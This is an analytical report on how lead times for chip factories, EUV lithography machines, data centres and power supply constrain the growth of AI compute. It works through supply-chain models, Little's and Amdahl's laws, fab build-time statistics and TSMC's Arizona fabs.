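# Lead times for chip factories, lithography machines and power plants as limits on the growth of AI compute

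## What must be built before AI compute can grow

AI systems run on specialised chips, which companies install by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres. Compute is the computing power those chips provide. Developers need it to train a model and then to run the finished model, which is called inference. People measure compute in chips, in arithmetic operations per second, or in the gigawatts of electricity that a data centre can draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

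Leaders of most major AI companies have said in public that they want more chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, updated in November 2026. Money does not fix this quickly, because chip factories take years to build, the factories depend on machines that only one company makes, and the finished chips need electricity to run. The factories, the machines and the power supply each have a lead time, which is the time from the decision or order until they are working.

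### One gigawatt, followed backwards

Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, a capital cost of $35 billion, and the computing power of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were released in 2022.

The data centre building is the simplest part. It holds AI chips, ordinary processors, storage, network switches, and cooling and power equipment. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle commission many of the large sites, but newcomers can also build them. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Dylan Patel says OpenAI has hired SoftBank Energy, which had never built a data centre before. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks individual data centres and chip factories.

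A site gets its electricity from the public grid, through a utility, or from on-site generators, which are often gas turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the large turbines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates that a site needs roughly twice its chips' rated draw, because servers, networks and cooling also use power.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, and an advanced one takes a year or longer to design, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Each chip arrives at the data centre as a package of several parts: one or more pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic (logic dies), stacks of fast, high-bandwidth memory beside them, and a base that connects the two. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the advanced logic dies and also assembles the packages. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make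 most of the high-bandwidth memory. This memory is the most expensive component, and Epoch AI judged that a shortage of it was perhaps the main limit on chip production in late 2025.

Both logic and memory start as wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, usually 30 centimetres across, on which a factory prints many chips at once. Patel has estimated how many of them go into a gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation:

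- about 55,000 wafers of "3-nanometre" logic (the label names a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer describes a real dimension);
- about 6,000 wafers of the older 5-nanometre logic;
- about 170,000 wafers of memory.

A gigawatt of AI compute takes nearly three times as many memory wafers as logic wafers, which helps explain why a memory shortage can delay chips whose logic is ready.

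A fab is a factory that processes wafers. TSMC has most of its fabs in Taiwan and is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Inside a fab, a wafer goes through thousands of steps that add and remove material. The most demanding is lithography, in which a machine projects the pattern of a mask, a kind of stencil, onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. One of them weighs 165 tons and costs $300 million to $400 million.

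Patel also estimated how many EUV machines are needed to make the chips for a gigawatt of data centre. A 3-nanometre wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million passes. The 5-nanometre and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year, so the work would take about three and a half machines a full year. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre that depends on them costs roughly $50 billion. These are one analyst's round numbers, given in conversation, and they apply to one generation of chips. Patel also doesn't account for newer EUV machines being faster. Even if the inputs are off by a good deal, the machines would still cost far less than the data centre.

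ASML has its own suppliers. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, a plant in Connecticut makes the moving stage that carries the mask, and the German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors that focus the light. According to Patel, ASML says there are more than ten thousand further suppliers behind these. A newcomer can put up the building at the start of this supply chain, but perhaps only one firm in the world knows how to make some of the parts at the far end.

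### The stock of compute and the yearly flow

The stock of compute is everything installed at a given moment, and the flow is what the industry adds in a quarter or a year. Fabs and memory plants set the flow, so a new fab raises the stock only gradually, through the chips it makes after it opens.

To add up chips of different power, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The world's stock exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it supplies to Google, according to Venkat Somala and Josh You in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is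 roughly an eighth of the January stock.

The best current figure for growth comes from Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), which found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly 6-fold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, and they may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin but had booked no sales of it by the end of its July quarter.

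Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives a higher number, 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two figures are consistent because this one measures growth in the stock and includes the surge of 2023. When growth in the flow slows, growth in the stock slows later.

If the flow has grown 2.5-fold a year for long enough, the stock grows at the same pace, so a year ago it was 40% of what it is now. About 60% of all compute is then less than a year old, and about 84% is less than two years old. If a shortage froze the flow at its present level, the stock would still nearly double in the first year. It would grow by about half in the second year and by about a third in the year after that. A shortage that stops chip production from expanding therefore takes a while to show up in total compute, where it appears as slower growth.

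Epoch AI derives these figures mostly from company revenues, disclosures and analysts' estimates, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. The figures cover the five large designers and do not subtract retired chips, which matters little while most chips are so new. More importantly for lead times, they count all the chips that suppliers have delivered, including any still in a warehouse waiting for electricity. A shortage of memory or wafers would therefore show in these data within a quarter or two, while a shortage of power could go unseen until buyers cut their orders.

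### More chips and better chips

The flow of compute can grow because factories ship more chips or because each chip does more. Epoch AI estimates that raw performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If the total flow grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips must also grow about 1.6-fold, so the two contribute about equally. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same even split in a different set of data, with the leading machines gaining 1.6-fold a year from more chips and 1.6-fold from better ones. The mix varies a lot over short periods. In the Broadcom quarter described above, the number of TPUs rose by about 65% and their total computing power doubled, so most of the growth came from volume.

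Making more chips requires more wafers, more memory and in time more fabs and EUV machines, but chips can also improve through design alone. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations share essentially the same manufacturing technology, yet Patel estimates that Blackwell performs around 20 times better when serving certain large models at a given speed, largely because of faster connections between chips. Peak operations per second do not capture gains of this kind, so forecasts that count only operations per second will understate how much useful work the same fabs can support. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, November 2026) reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

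Some of the performance gain per chip comes from using more silicon. A Blackwell package contains two large logic dies, compared with one in a Hopper package. Lower numerical precision also lets a chip do more operations by making each one less exact, but the gains from this are mostly exhausted. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

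Growth in AI compute still requires more electricity, even as chips become more efficient. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. If the total computing power of the chips added each year grows 2.5-fold annually while efficiency grows 1.4-fold, the electrical power needed to run those additions grows about 1.8-fold. This estimate is rough because it divides two averages, but it shows why power plants, as well as chip factories, can limit growth.

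Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030* projected that installed capacity would keep growing about 2.3-fold a year until the end of the decade. It listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons that trend might not hold.

### How long each link takes

The lead times below are orders of magnitude. They are round numbers for orientation, and real projects fall on both sides of them.

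| Link | Rough lead time | What fills the time |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1 year, up to 2 for the largest | Site works, construction, fitting out |
| Fab | 2–3 years, plus the yield ramp | Cleanroom construction, installing and tuning machines |
| EUV machine | 1–2 years | Making optics and other modules, assembly, testing, reassembly at the fab |
| Grid connection | 2–5 years, sometimes more | Studies, agreements, new lines and substations |
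| Gas plant | 3–5 years | Waiting for a turbine, permits, construction |
| Nuclear plant | 10 years or more | Licensing, construction, commissioning |

According to Patel, a fab takes two to three years to build. That figure excludes the yield ramp, the period after a fab opens in which its engineers raise the share of working chips to a commercial level. Patel gives a lead time of under a year for data centres, with Amazon's fastest at eight months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

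Adding up the rows would overstate the total wait, because companies order many of these items at the same time and well in advance. Google's capital spending for 2026, about $180 billion by Patel's figures, includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 and construction work on data centres for 2027.

Almost every lead time in the table is longer than the nine months in which the amount of new compute added per year doubles. If that trend holds, a fab that takes two and a half years to build will open in a market that absorbs about ten times as much new compute per year as when the company decided to build it. Someone has to pay for the fab before that market exists, believing that it will. Patel complains that many suppliers in the chip industry don't believe it will, because they have lived through earlier booms and busts, and so they plan for less than their customers want.

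A lead time includes physical work, such as assembling an EUV machine and testing it again at the customer's site; paperwork, such as the studies a utility makes before it connects a new plant; and waiting for a place in a supplier's order book or for a board to approve the money. AI systems can already do a lot of design, analysis and drafting, so they can probably help with some of this more than the rest. Which of these times could AI shorten, and what sets the others?

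## How a lead time limits growth, and when it does not

A supplier can take years to fill an order and still double its output every year, because lead time and output are different quantities. Lead time runs from the decision or order to a working machine, including any wait before production starts and any installation after delivery. Cycle time is the time one unit spends in production, from the start of assembly to shipping. Production rate is the number of working units the supplier finishes per year. OpenDANS's *PPC Glossary* also counts only working units, defining output as the average quantity of non-defective parts per unit of time. McGraw Hill's *Glossary* instead uses "cycle time" for the interval between one finished unit and the next, which is the reciprocal of the production rate.

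A hypothetical maker of large machines has 20 assembly bays. Each machine occupies a bay for 20 weeks, so the firm finishes one a week. A new order waits 52 weeks for a bay, and installation at the customer's site takes 10 weeks after assembly. The cycle time is 20 weeks, the production rate is 52 machines a year, and the lead time is 82 weeks. If half the waiting customers cancel, the lead time falls by 26 weeks, but the firm makes no more machines. If the firm opens an identical second hall, its production rate doubles while its cycle time stays at 20 weeks.

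### Ordering ahead

Suppose every fab takes three years to build. If the number of fabs started doubles every year, the number opened will also double every year. The lead time delays this growth by three years but does not reduce its rate. It does limit the response to unforeseen demand, because a fab started after the demand appears will not open for three years.

Ordering fabs ahead of demand requires large orders. Epoch AI estimates that new compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If, for illustration, compute per wafer grows 1.4-fold a year, slightly slower than performance per chip because newer chips use more silicon, the number of wafers for AI must grow by 2.5/1.4, or about 1.79-fold a year. A company that orders a fab today therefore has to plan for a market that will need 5.7 times today's output in three years. Fabs ordered in the past two years should already be on track to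 raise output to 3.2 times today's level. This year's orders have to supply the rest, which is 2.5 times all current AI wafer production.

Demand for AI chips has already outrun this kind of planning once. A fab ordered after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could not have opened in time for the 2023 surge in AI chip sales. The extra chips must have come from better designs and from fabs that already existed or were nearly finished, whose owners gave AI a larger share of their capacity. Shifting capacity works while AI uses a small share of the world's advanced wafers. As that share rises, less capacity remains to be taken from phones and ordinary computers, and the lead time of new fabs matters more.

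### What a wrong forecast costs

Errors in a growth forecast compound over the lead time. The table compares a one-year lead time with a three-year lead time, on the assumption that owners build exactly the capacity they expect the market to need.

| Yearly wafer growth that owners plan for | Yearly growth in demand | Result with a one-year lead | Result with a three-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
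| 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 16% too little capacity | 41% too little |
| 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold | 16% of capacity idle | 41% idle |
| 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold | 33% idle | 70% idle |
| 1.8-fold | none | 44% idle | 82% idle |

An owner who notices the mistake a year after ordering can correct it only from the fourth year. Still, a shortfall looks smaller when expressed as a delay. When new compute grows 2.5-fold a year, adding 41% less than the trend means running about seven months behind.

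A shortage of capacity mostly hurts a fab's customers, while idle capacity hurts its owner. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) uses a standard model of this choice, the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how much to stock before knowing the demand. If each missing unit costs the seller m and each unsold unit costs u, the cheapest policy on average is to stock enough to cover demand with probability m/(m+u). If an idle slot costs a fab owner three times as much as a missed sale, the owner should therefore cover demand with a probability of only one quarter, and customers should expect shortages three times out of four, even if everyone's forecasts are sound. A customer who would lose far more than the owner from a shortage can change this by paying for capacity in advance, as Google has done with its deposits on turbines. Large sums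 are at risk, since capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Economists call the delay between investment and usable capacity "time to build". *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1982) included this delay in a model of the whole economy by assuming that new productive capital takes more than one period to construct. Earlier models had let capital appear within a single period, sometimes with an extra cost for investing quickly. Kydland and Prescott argued that this cost could not stand in for the delay, and their simple model fitted fluctuations in the post-war American economy surprisingly well. *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) tested a very similar model, but its results conflicted and much of the variation in spending on structures and equipment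 remained unexplained. It is therefore doubtful how much of the business cycle comes from construction delays, though the delays themselves are easy to observe.

Two studies suggest that owners can do little to speed up a project once they see that their forecast was wrong. Koeva Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time-To-Build*, collected newspaper and trade-journal reports on new plants and found that construction took about two years in most industries, in booms and slumps alike. Only 9% of the firms delayed or abandoned their projects. Fernandes and Rigato (2024), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, found more flexibility in data on individual projects in India. When credit became scarce, the chance that a firm would complete a project in the following quarter rose by 6%, which suggests that firms sped up work already in progress. That effect is too small to make up for a wrong forecast when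 a fab is three years away.

Koeva Brooks found that build times generally did not depend on a project's size, but Fernandes and Rigato found that they rose 0.18% for each 1% increase in cost. At that rate, a project that costs ten times as much takes about 50% longer, a relation weak enough that it could be missed in a small sample. Epoch AI has used a similar rule, in which lead times grow with scale, to forecast compute.

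### Why suppliers distrust a full order book

A supplier deep in the chain, such as a firm that makes parts for EUV machines, sees its customers' orders rather than how many people use AI, and orders swing more than use does. Suppose a cloud company installs 100 server racks a month and waits six months for delivery, so it keeps 600 on order. Its needs then rise to 110 a month, and it expects them to stay there. It now wants 660 on order, so this month it orders 110 to replace the racks it installed and 60 more to fill the pipeline. A 10% rise in use has raised orders by 70%. With a delivery time of one month, the company would have ordered only 120.

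Lee and colleagues proved that this amplification, which they call the bullwhip effect, grows with the lead time even when every buyer behaves rationally. In their model demand varies around an average, and a fraction r of each period's departure from the average carries over into the next. If delivery takes v periods, their result gives

variance of orders / variance of demand = 1 + 2r(1 − r^(v+1))(1 − r^(v+2)) / (1 − r)

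With quarterly periods and r = 0.8, the ratio is about 1.6 when delivery is immediate, 5 when it takes a year and 8 when it takes three years. The model describes a retailer who can return unsold stock for free and whose demand has no upward trend, so these numbers are not estimates for chip factories, but they do show how strongly the delay can affect the ratio.

Each firm in a supply chain adds the same kind of exaggeration to the orders it receives. Lee and colleagues report that at Hewlett-Packard, resellers' orders for printers swung much more than customers' purchases, and orders to the company's own chip division swung even more. They also mention that DRAM, the kind of memory used in high-bandwidth stacks, has a reputation for being far more volatile than the computer market it serves.

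Shortages make the orders even less informative. Suppose a supplier has 200 units and shares them out in proportion to orders. If three buyers each need 100 and order that many, each gets 67. If one orders 150, it gets 86 and the other two get 57. All three have a reason to inflate their orders, and the excess orders disappear when supply recovers. Dylan Patel complains that chip suppliers plan for less than their customers want. Some of that caution may come from misjudging AI, but a supplier who has seen inflated orders before has good reason to discount them.

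Lee and colleagues suggest several remedies. Suppliers can ask for data on final sales, as computer makers did with their resellers. They can ration supply based on past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, or make buyers reserve capacity and limit how much they can change their orders. Shorter lead times also help, because buyers then need to keep less on order.

### When a shorter cycle time raises output

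The machine maker with 20 bays illustrates Little's law, a theorem that the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

units in progress = production rate × cycle time

The proof of Little's law is to count the same thing in two ways. If 52 machines each spend 20 weeks on the floor over a year, the total is 1,040 machine-weeks. Dividing by 52 weeks gives an average of 20 machines on the floor at any moment. Little (2011) explains in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* that this works because each unit counted in the system is also, at that moment, adding to its own waiting time.

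If the floor has room for only 20 machines, the production rate cannot exceed 20 divided by the assembly time. Cutting assembly from 20 weeks to 16 raises the limit from 52 machines a year to 65, with no new building. ASML's efforts to shorten assembly can therefore raise output as well as bring delivery dates forward, but only if everything else needed for production also speeds up. If mirrors still arrive at a rate of one set a week, the firm still finishes 52 machines a year, and four of its bays are empty.

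A fab's output is usually limited by the capacity of its busiest machines. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a chip factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in progress, so each wafer takes 45 days on average. Wafers spend most of that time waiting, according to the engineering website EmbeddedRelated. If better scheduling cut the number in progress to 30,000, each wafer would take 30 days, but the factory would still finish 1,000 a day because its busiest machines could not handle more. Customers would get their first chips 15 days sooner, and engineers would learn sooner whether a process change had worked.

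A manager therefore cannot use Little's law to predict which of the three quantities will change. The law also requires averages over a fairly stable period, because a plant that is still filling up has more units in progress than one would calculate from its finished output.

### Which steps hold up the finish date

Building a chip factory or a power plant takes many steps, some of which can happen at the same time. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, and it determines the finish date.

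Consider a hypothetical data centre whose design takes 2 months, permit review 4, construction 14 and testing 4. These steps happen one after another, so the project takes 24 months. The company orders transformers when the design is ready, and they arrive 12 months later, in month 14. Nobody needs them until testing starts in month 20, so getting them in half the time would not shorten the project. But if transformers took 20 months, they would arrive in month 22 and the project would take 26 months. The permit and construction would then have two months to spare, so a faster permit would save no time.

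For steps that follow one another, a formula from computing gives the gain from speeding up one of them. If a task takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the original 24-month project, design takes 2 months, so p is about 0.083. If AI makes design ten times faster, the speed-up is 1/(0.917 + 0.0083), or about 1.08, and the project takes 22.2 months. With instant design it would still take 22 months, since the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

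The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who made the argument in words. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), he observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping on data, which apparently had to run in sequence. He estimated that even if programmers cut that share by half or more, many processors working together would reach at most five to seven times the sequential speed.

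Amdahl's formula assumes that the list of steps is fixed, that they run strictly in sequence, and that speeding up one doesn't change the others. It can overstate how much time a tool saves if the task was never on the critical path, or if another chain becomes the longest. In the example with 12-month transformers, cutting construction from 14 months to 7 should move the finish up to month 17 under the formula, but the transformers don't arrive until month 14, so the project finishes in month 18.

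Perhaps more often, the formula makes a delay look more permanent than it is. A company can remove a step by choosing a site that already has its permit. It can overlap steps by ordering transformers before the design is final, at the risk of ordering the wrong ones. It can replace a step by installing generators when the grid connection would take too long. Faster design may also mean better design, with fewer mistakes to fix later. That would shorten construction, which the formula treats as unchanged.

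The amount of work need not stay fixed either. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for three programs in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence. Amdahl's formula would have allowed only about 110 to 200. The results differed because users run bigger problems on a bigger machine, and processors can share most of the extra work. Gustafson measured how much more work the machine did in a given time, whereas Amdahl's formula gives how much sooner a fixed job ends. Similarly, building ten fabs at once, with enough workers and equipment for all of them, multiplies the capacity that opens in three years but does not make any one fab open sooner.

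## How long a chip factory takes, from permit to working wafers

A fab takes two to four years to build in any country, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That time covers permits, construction, installing machines and getting them to make working chips.

Most of the money for a chip factory goes to the machines. Exyte, a German company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, estimates that a large new one costs more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the building and its utilities, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. An owner who is unsure about demand can therefore put up the building early, for about a quarter of the total cost, and buy the machines later. If the demand appears, a good part of the lead time will already have passed.

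### Site and permits

A fab needs a large plot away from highways and railways, because vibration disturbs the machines. It also uses about five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes, by VerWey's figures. Singapore keeps industrial plots ready with roads and power, and some finished buildings with chilled water and gas, so chipmakers there can skip most of this phase. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, bought the land in December and began construction in April 2021, according to Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*.

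In the United States, the permits that most often delay a large fab are those required by the Clean Air Act. Fabs use solvents, acids and fluorine gases, and a plant that could emit more than certain amounts must get a permit before construction starts. State and local agencies issue most of these permits, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can comment on the drafts. A White House advisory council estimated in 2017 that the process can take 12 to 18 months for large projects. VerWey and CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* both repeat this estimate, so they don't independently confirm it, and it predates the current building boom. TSMC broke ground in Arizona 11 months after announcing its plant there. The EPA has since set a target of six months per decision. Since September 2025 it has also let builders put up parts of a plant that emit nothing,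 such as the shell, while they wait for the air permit.

Air permits still matter once a fab is running, because its engineers keep changing the equipment. Intel once held a flexible permit in Oregon that capped emissions for the whole site and left the details to the company. VerWey reports that Intel made 150 to 200 changes under it that would otherwise have needed separate approval, saving hundreds of business days.

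Federal money can also subject a fab to the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major actions. A subsidy can count as one of those actions, so a company that paid for a fab by itself could avoid this review, but the same fab with a grant under the CHIPS Act of 2022 would have to go through it. Full environmental impact statements filed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average. That average is a poor guide to how long a fab would wait, because it covers all kinds of projects, including highways and pipelines, and many projects need only a shorter assessment.

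Congress removed much of this risk in October 2024 with the Building Chips in America Act. A subsidised fab is now exempt from the review if its construction began by the end of 2024, if its only federal money is loans or loan guarantees, or if federal money covers no more than 10% of its cost. The exemption mainly protected projects that were already under way. The law did not change the Clean Air Act or the Clean Water Act, and a new site can still face a long review. Micron announced a memory complex near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026, after a joint state and federal environmental study.

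### Building the shell and installing the machines

According to Exyte, building a large fab takes 30 million to 40 million hours of work, 785,000 cubic yards of concrete and 5,600 miles of cable. TSMC (2022) reports that more than 10,000 construction workers helped to build its Arizona site. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, 10,000 workers would need 21 months to complete 35 million hours of work. A larger crew could in principle finish sooner, but only so many electricians and pipefitters fit into one building, and many have to wait for other workers to finish.

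Building the structure of the first Arizona fab took 15 months, from April 2021 to July 2022. Builders then make a cleanroom inside the structure, where fans push air through filters to remove dust that would ruin the chips. Pumps, pipes and chemical supplies fill the floor below. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* reports that mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems have arrived late on too many recent projects, even when they were ordered well in advance and the supplier had confirmed the date.

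Crews then install the machines, of which a big fab holds about 2,000. Each has some 50 connections for power, water, gases, vacuum and exhaust, or about 100,000 in all. At ten machines a day, hooking up the whole fab would take 200 working days, but owners usually start production with only part of the floor equipped and add machines over the following years. A single EUV machine has a long lead time and arrives in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

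Then engineers must qualify the line. They check that each machine meets its specification and that machines of the same kind give the same result. They run test wafers through parts of the process and then through all of it. Customers also test their designs on the new line, since a design that works when made in Taiwan may behave slightly differently when made in another factory.

Many of these phases can overlap. The owner can order machines before the foundations have set, train staff at an older fab, and install equipment at one end of the cleanroom while builders finish the other. But sensitive machines cannot go in until the floor is steady and the air is clean, and no wafer can be finished until the fab has at least one working machine for every kind of step.

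### Why a wafer takes months, and the yield ramp takes longer

Engineers build a chip in layers. For each layer, they deposit a film, coat it with light-sensitive material, expose the pattern, etch it, clean the wafer and measure the result. Each layer sits on the one below, so extra machines let a fab process more wafers at once, but it still has to make each wafer's layers one after another. A common rule of thumb is 1 to 1.5 days per patterned layer, including waiting, so an advanced chip with 60 to 80 such layers takes two to four months. A fab can rush an urgent batch by letting it jump every queue, but this slows the other wafers.

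When the first wafers come out of a new fab, many of their chips don't work. Particles flake off the inside of a machine and break a wire, one layer sits a few nanometres out of line with the layer below, or an etching step cuts slightly too deep near the wafer's edge. If fatal defects fall at random, a simple model gives the yield, which is the share of chips that work:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the chip's area in square centimetres, and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The largest AI dies cover about 8 square centimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, while a phone processor covers about 1 square centimetre.

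| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

A new line can be profitable for phone chips while it is still nearly useless for large AI chips. A wafer holds about 65 of the large dies, and cutting defects from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimetre raises output from 13 good dies per wafer to 29 without new machines. In practice, designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones, so the real yield of AI chips is higher than the formula suggests.

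The yield ramp is slow because engineers often can't tell whether a fix worked until the wafer is finished. If each round of fixes removes 40% of the remaining defects, three rounds bring the defect density D from 0.5 to about 0.11. Those rounds take nine months if each wafer takes three months, and six months if each takes two. Fabs shorten the ramp by inspecting wafers between steps, running only the part of the process they want to study, and testing several fixes at once on different batches. Better analysis, including with AI, can reduce the number of rounds, but each full round still takes as long as a wafer needs to get through the fab.

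A fab that copies an established process starts with most of the fixes already known. TSMC's first Arizona fab reached yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. A new process takes longer to ramp up. TSMC plans to start "risk production" of its next generation, A14, in 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the company's October 2026 earnings call. In risk production, customers order wafers before the process is fully proven.

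Even after a fab starts "volume production", its output can be modest. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, but in the third quarter of 2026 it brought in only 8% of the company's wafer revenue, compared with 33% for 3-nanometre chips. A forecast that counts a fab's full capacity from its opening date will be too high for a year or more.

### What the average build times measure

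VerWey used an industry database to compare about 635 chip factories built on new sites around the world between 1990 and 2020. On average, 682 days, or a little over 22 months, passed between the start of construction and the start of production.

| Region | Average days from construction start to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
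| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

Most of the fabs in the Americas are in the United States, where the average build time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s. The number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22 over the same period, so a few difficult projects could have raised the later average considerably. China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, while the country built 95 fabs. Taiwan's average was 642 days in the 2010s.

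Size made little difference to build times, which fits Koeva Brooks's finding that they generally do not depend on a project's size. For fabs that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month, regional averages ranged from 655 days in China to 731 in Taiwan, close to the figure for all fabs. The United States built no fab that large on a new site in those 30 years.

These averages run from the start of construction to the start of production, so they exclude the site selection, design and permitting that come before and the yield ramp that comes after. They also exclude extensions of existing fabs, which are a large part of what TSMC and Samsung build. Only fabs that had opened by December 2020 are included, so a slow project that began in 2018 would be missing, which makes the last decade look somewhat faster than it was.

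VerWey blames American permitting for part of the gap with Asia, but the data do not support this very well. If the measured period begins after the preconstruction permits, those permits cannot explain why it grew by 253 days, though they may explain some of the delay outside that period. Lack of practice is a more convincing cause of slow construction. McKinsey notes that the United States had gone more than 20 years without large-scale fab construction, and that few of its builders had experience with it. Exyte's technology chief, Herbert Blaschitz, says that Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing contains, because the crews do this work every day and don't need the detail.

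Blaschitz gives a wider gap than VerWey does. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts the average in Taiwan at 19 months, and Blaschitz gave figures of 38 months for the United States and 34 for Europe in an industry talk.

| | Clock starts | Clock stops | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey, fabs of the 2010s | Start of construction | Start of production | 21 months | 30 months |
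| Exyte, Taiwan | Permitting and design | Handover to the owner | 19 months | – |
| Exyte, United States | Permitting and design | Fab can start wafers | – | 38 months |

Exyte's American figure is eight months longer than VerWey's, about what one would expect if it also covers permits and design. Its Taiwanese figure is shorter than VerWey's even though it starts earlier, probably because a builder can hand over a fab before the owner has installed and tested all the machines. Blaschitz's claim that a Western fab takes twice as long therefore compares times that end at different stages. By VerWey's figures for the 2010s, which use the same start and end points for both countries, American fabs took about 1.4 times as long. Exyte also has a commercial interest in showing a large gap, because it sells a digital model of the fab that lets engineers find problems before construction.

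In McKinsey's one measured example of better management, a central system for tracking progress and risks cut eight weeks from a recent fab project. That would be about 5% of a 38-month project.

### TSMC in Arizona, fab by fab

TSMC has started several fabs on the same site in Phoenix, with many of the same contractors and regulators. If practice makes building faster, the later fabs there should take less time than the first.

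TSMC's first Arizona fab began construction in April 2021, took in its first machines in December 2022 and reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024. The second fab's frame got its final steel beam in February 2024 (GPEC, *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab*, 2024), and its construction was finished by April 2025 (TrendForce, *TSMC Ramps Up Overseas Expansion*, 2025). TSMC broke ground on the third fab that same month (In Business Phoenix, *High-Volume Chip Producer TSMC Arizona*). Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, puts the move-in of machines in the last quarter of 2026 for the second fab and September 2027 for the third.

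| | First fab (4 nm) | Second fab (3 nm) | Third fab (2 nm and A16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction under way | April 2021 | December 2022 | April 2025 |
| First machines | December 2022 | Late 2026 | September 2027 (plan) |
| Volume production | Late 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (plan) | By the end of the decade (plan) |
| Construction to machines | 20 months | 46–48 months | 29 months |
| Machines to volume production | 22–24 months | 7–11 months | – |
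| Whole span | 42–44 months | 55–57 months | – |

The second fab will take about a year longer than the first to go from groundbreaking to volume production, and all of the extra time comes before the equipment arrives. About a year and a half passed between the end of construction and the equipment's arrival. Some of that time may have been spent fitting out the cleanroom, but most of it seems to reflect either a decision about when to buy machines or a wait for suppliers to deliver them. TSMC's finance chief said on the October 2026 call that equipment was in short supply.

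Once the machines arrive, TSMC expects to need less than half the time the first fab took. In 2023 the company blamed delays at the first fab on a shortage of workers skilled at installing equipment, and it now has a trained workforce and a running factory next door. The expected speedup is the best sign of learning at the site, though it is still a plan. The third fab is also due to get its machines sooner after groundbreaking than the second did, but later than the first.

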